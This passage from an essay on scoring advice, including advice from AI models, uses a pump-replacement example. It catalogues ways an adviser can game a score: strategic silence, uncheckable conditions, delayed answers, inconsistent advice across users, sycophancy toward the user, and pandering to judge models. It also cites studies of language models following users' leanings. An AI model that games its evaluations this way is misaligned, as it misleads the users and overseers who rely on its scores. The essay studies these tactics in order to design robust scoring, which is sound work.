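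*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) points out that a neutral "don't know" can signal an intermediate risk, so silence isn't always evasion. A manager who noticed that this adviser is silent only at 30% could replace those pumps and bring the regret back to 350. The scorer should then count silence as "replace it", provided the manager adopted that rule before the outcomes were known.

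### Conditions, delays and safe answers

An adviser can get the same benefit as staying silent by attaching conditions that it knows nobody will check. If it says "replace it if the seal has hardened" about each pump in the middle group, and the scorer drops advice with unresolved conditions, the average is 2.0 again. The coding rules prevent this by requiring scorers to treat advice with an uncheckable condition as unconditional.

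Stakes on such advice need a refund rule. The prediction market *Augur* (2015) pays every outcome equally when a question turns out to be invalid. A failure ticket bought at 0.2 would pay 0.5, so an adviser could profit by buying tickets on pumps whose outcome nobody can establish. Refunding the ticket price removes that profit.

Scorers shouldn't penalise all conditional advice. *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022) presents a model in which experts worried about their reputations may give blanket advice even when they could have said which action suits which circumstances.

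An adviser can also score well on the pumps it mentions by waiting until they shake violently, when they are easy to judge. Counting silence as "leave it" from the first day penalizes the adviser for every failure that happens before it speaks. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a version of this for forecasts, in which the score is averaged over the whole time a question is open and counts as zero until the first forecast.

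Scoring too early biases the results, because failures come to light as they happen but a pump can't be counted as having held until the shutdown. If a scorer tallies results after three weeks for the pumps left in service, the only known outcomes will be failures, and an adviser that always said "replace it" will look perfect. Metaculus therefore keeps a question that closes early in its original scoring period. Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting* that when early outcomes are rewarded early, impatient forecasters gain by overstating the chance that an event happens soon, and they find signs of this in tournament data. The plant can avoid this incentive by giving all rewards at the shutdown.

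Advisers with many users can also give opposite advice to users in the same situation. If an adviser tells one plant to replace a pump with a 30% chance of failure and tells another to leave an identical one, its expected regret is 7 + 12 = 19, against 14 for honest advice to both. The two-error score detects this if the record includes every user's result, but not if the vendor chooses which customers to quote or if dissatisfied customers drop out.

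Some language models adapt their verdicts to the user. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions, each once with a user who leaned one way and once with a user who leaned the other. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies, and Grok 4.6 tended to push its own view. These questions have no correct answers, so the results don't show what the models would say about a pump, but the plant can easily use the same test. It can describe one pump twice, once as a manager who wants to replace it and once as a manager who wants to wait. Half the difference between the two answers measures how far the adviser follows the user, and their average shows which way it leans on its own.

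An adviser benefits especially from following the user if people check only what surprises them. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) models a company that wants its assistant to look reliable, and finds that answers close to the user's expectations benefit from less scrutiny. If the plant opens old pumps only when the advice was unexpected, its adviser has the same incentive to agree with the manager, but choosing at random which pumps to open removes that incentive.

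Finally, an adviser can retreat to whichever action produces no evidence against it. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, model an expert who chooses between a safe option, whose outcome nobody learns from, and a risky one that visibly succeeds or fails. At a plant that scraps its old pumps unopened, replacement is the safe option. In their model, the expert takes the risky one only if its chance of success is above

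F / (S + b + F),

where F is the reputation lost by a visible failure, S is the reputation gained by a visible success, and b is a bonus for success. If F is 24 and S is 1, the expert will leave a pump in service only when its chance of holding is above 96%, and so replaces all 100. A bonus of 5 lowers the cutoff to 80%, which is the plant's own, and the expected regret falls from 800 to 350. The difficulty is that the plant has to know how much the expert cares about its reputation.

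In other cases, the uneventful choice is to do nothing. *OMIT the Action* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models judged harmful actions more severely than equally harmful omissions, and the gap was larger than in people. An adviser can also avoid committing by referring the user to someone else. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of 41 models' mental health advice, 85% of 35,055 replies recommended consulting a professional. Referral is often right for a patient, and the models recommended it less often to clinicians (66%) than to patients and caregivers (95%), so it wasn't purely automatic. But if an adviser gives the same referral for pumps at 5% and at 80%, the scorer should treat it as silence.

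### The schemes side by side

The amounts are expected totals for honest advice on the 100 pumps.

| Scheme | What the scorer must know | What it elicits | What honest advice earns | Main way to game it | Sign of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether each pump would have failed | The likelier outcome | 74 right, when 86 is possible | Ignore the costs | High accuracy with expensive misses |
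| Two-error score | Outcomes and both costs | Whether the risk is above the threshold | Regret of 350, the lowest possible | Skip the hard pumps | Silence clustered at middling risks |
| Confidence target of 0.75 | Outcomes | Whether confidence is above the target | 50 points | Make weaker, safer claims | Vague wording and short deadlines |
| Linear stakes, capped | Outcomes and a ticket price | The side of the threshold | 18 with full stakes, 5.25 with graded ones | Stake the maximum every time | Every stake at the cap |
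| Quadratic stakes | Outcomes and a ticket price | A probability | 2.625 | Gamble when only first place pays | Larger stakes late in a contest |
| Brier score of followed actions | Results of what the plant did | The most predictable action | 94.3, when 100 is possible | Recommend whatever is easy to predict | Near-perfect forecasts and high costs |
| Share rule | What the result was worth to the plant | The best action | 44.5 | Pick easy customers | A lead that vanishes when pumps are assigned at random |
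| Reader's forecast | Outcomes and how the reader interprets words | Text that gives this reader the right probability | Penalty of 10.75 | Exploit the reader's habits | Other readers forecast worse from the same text |
| Extracted claims and a formula | Outcomes and how common each fault is | Whether the risk is above the usual rate | 61.25 | Word claims so that the program misreads them | A paraphrase changes the score |
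| Judge model | The payments and the judge's error rate | What the judge will accept | 7,300 with an accurate judge | Pander to the judge or influence it | Rulings that differ from the engineers' |

### Choosing a scheme

If the plant knows its costs, it should state them and use the two-error score. There is now fairly good evidence that capable models respond to stated costs. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) asked models for the chance that a patient needed emergency care and, separately, for a recommendation. They then worked out what ratio of costs would explain the answers. When the researchers didn't state a ratio, the implied one varied widely between models. When they did, GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 moved in the right direction but not far enough. GPT-5-mini hardly moved unless it could reason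 first. A plant should still run the price test on its own adviser.

If nobody knows the costs, quadratic stakes are the better choice because the scorer can apply the threshold later. For advice already on record, the only option is to compute the regret across the plausible range of costs.

Either method requires the plant to learn the outcome whether or not it removes a pump, at least for a random sample of the pumps it removes. Where no inspection is possible, as with a job that someone turned down, the share rule is the safest option. An adviser's pay should depend on the Brier score of followed actions only if the adviser has no influence over the action.

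A researcher who only wants to compare old transcripts needs only regret and the number of unanswered questions. If the score will be used to train the adviser, set its pay or award it a contract, the rules for silence, conditions and deadlines must be set before the first recommendation, and the record must include every user. Judge models are the riskiest choice in that setting. If the advice is free text, it is safer to have a model extract the recommendation, then score it by formula against the engineers' findings.
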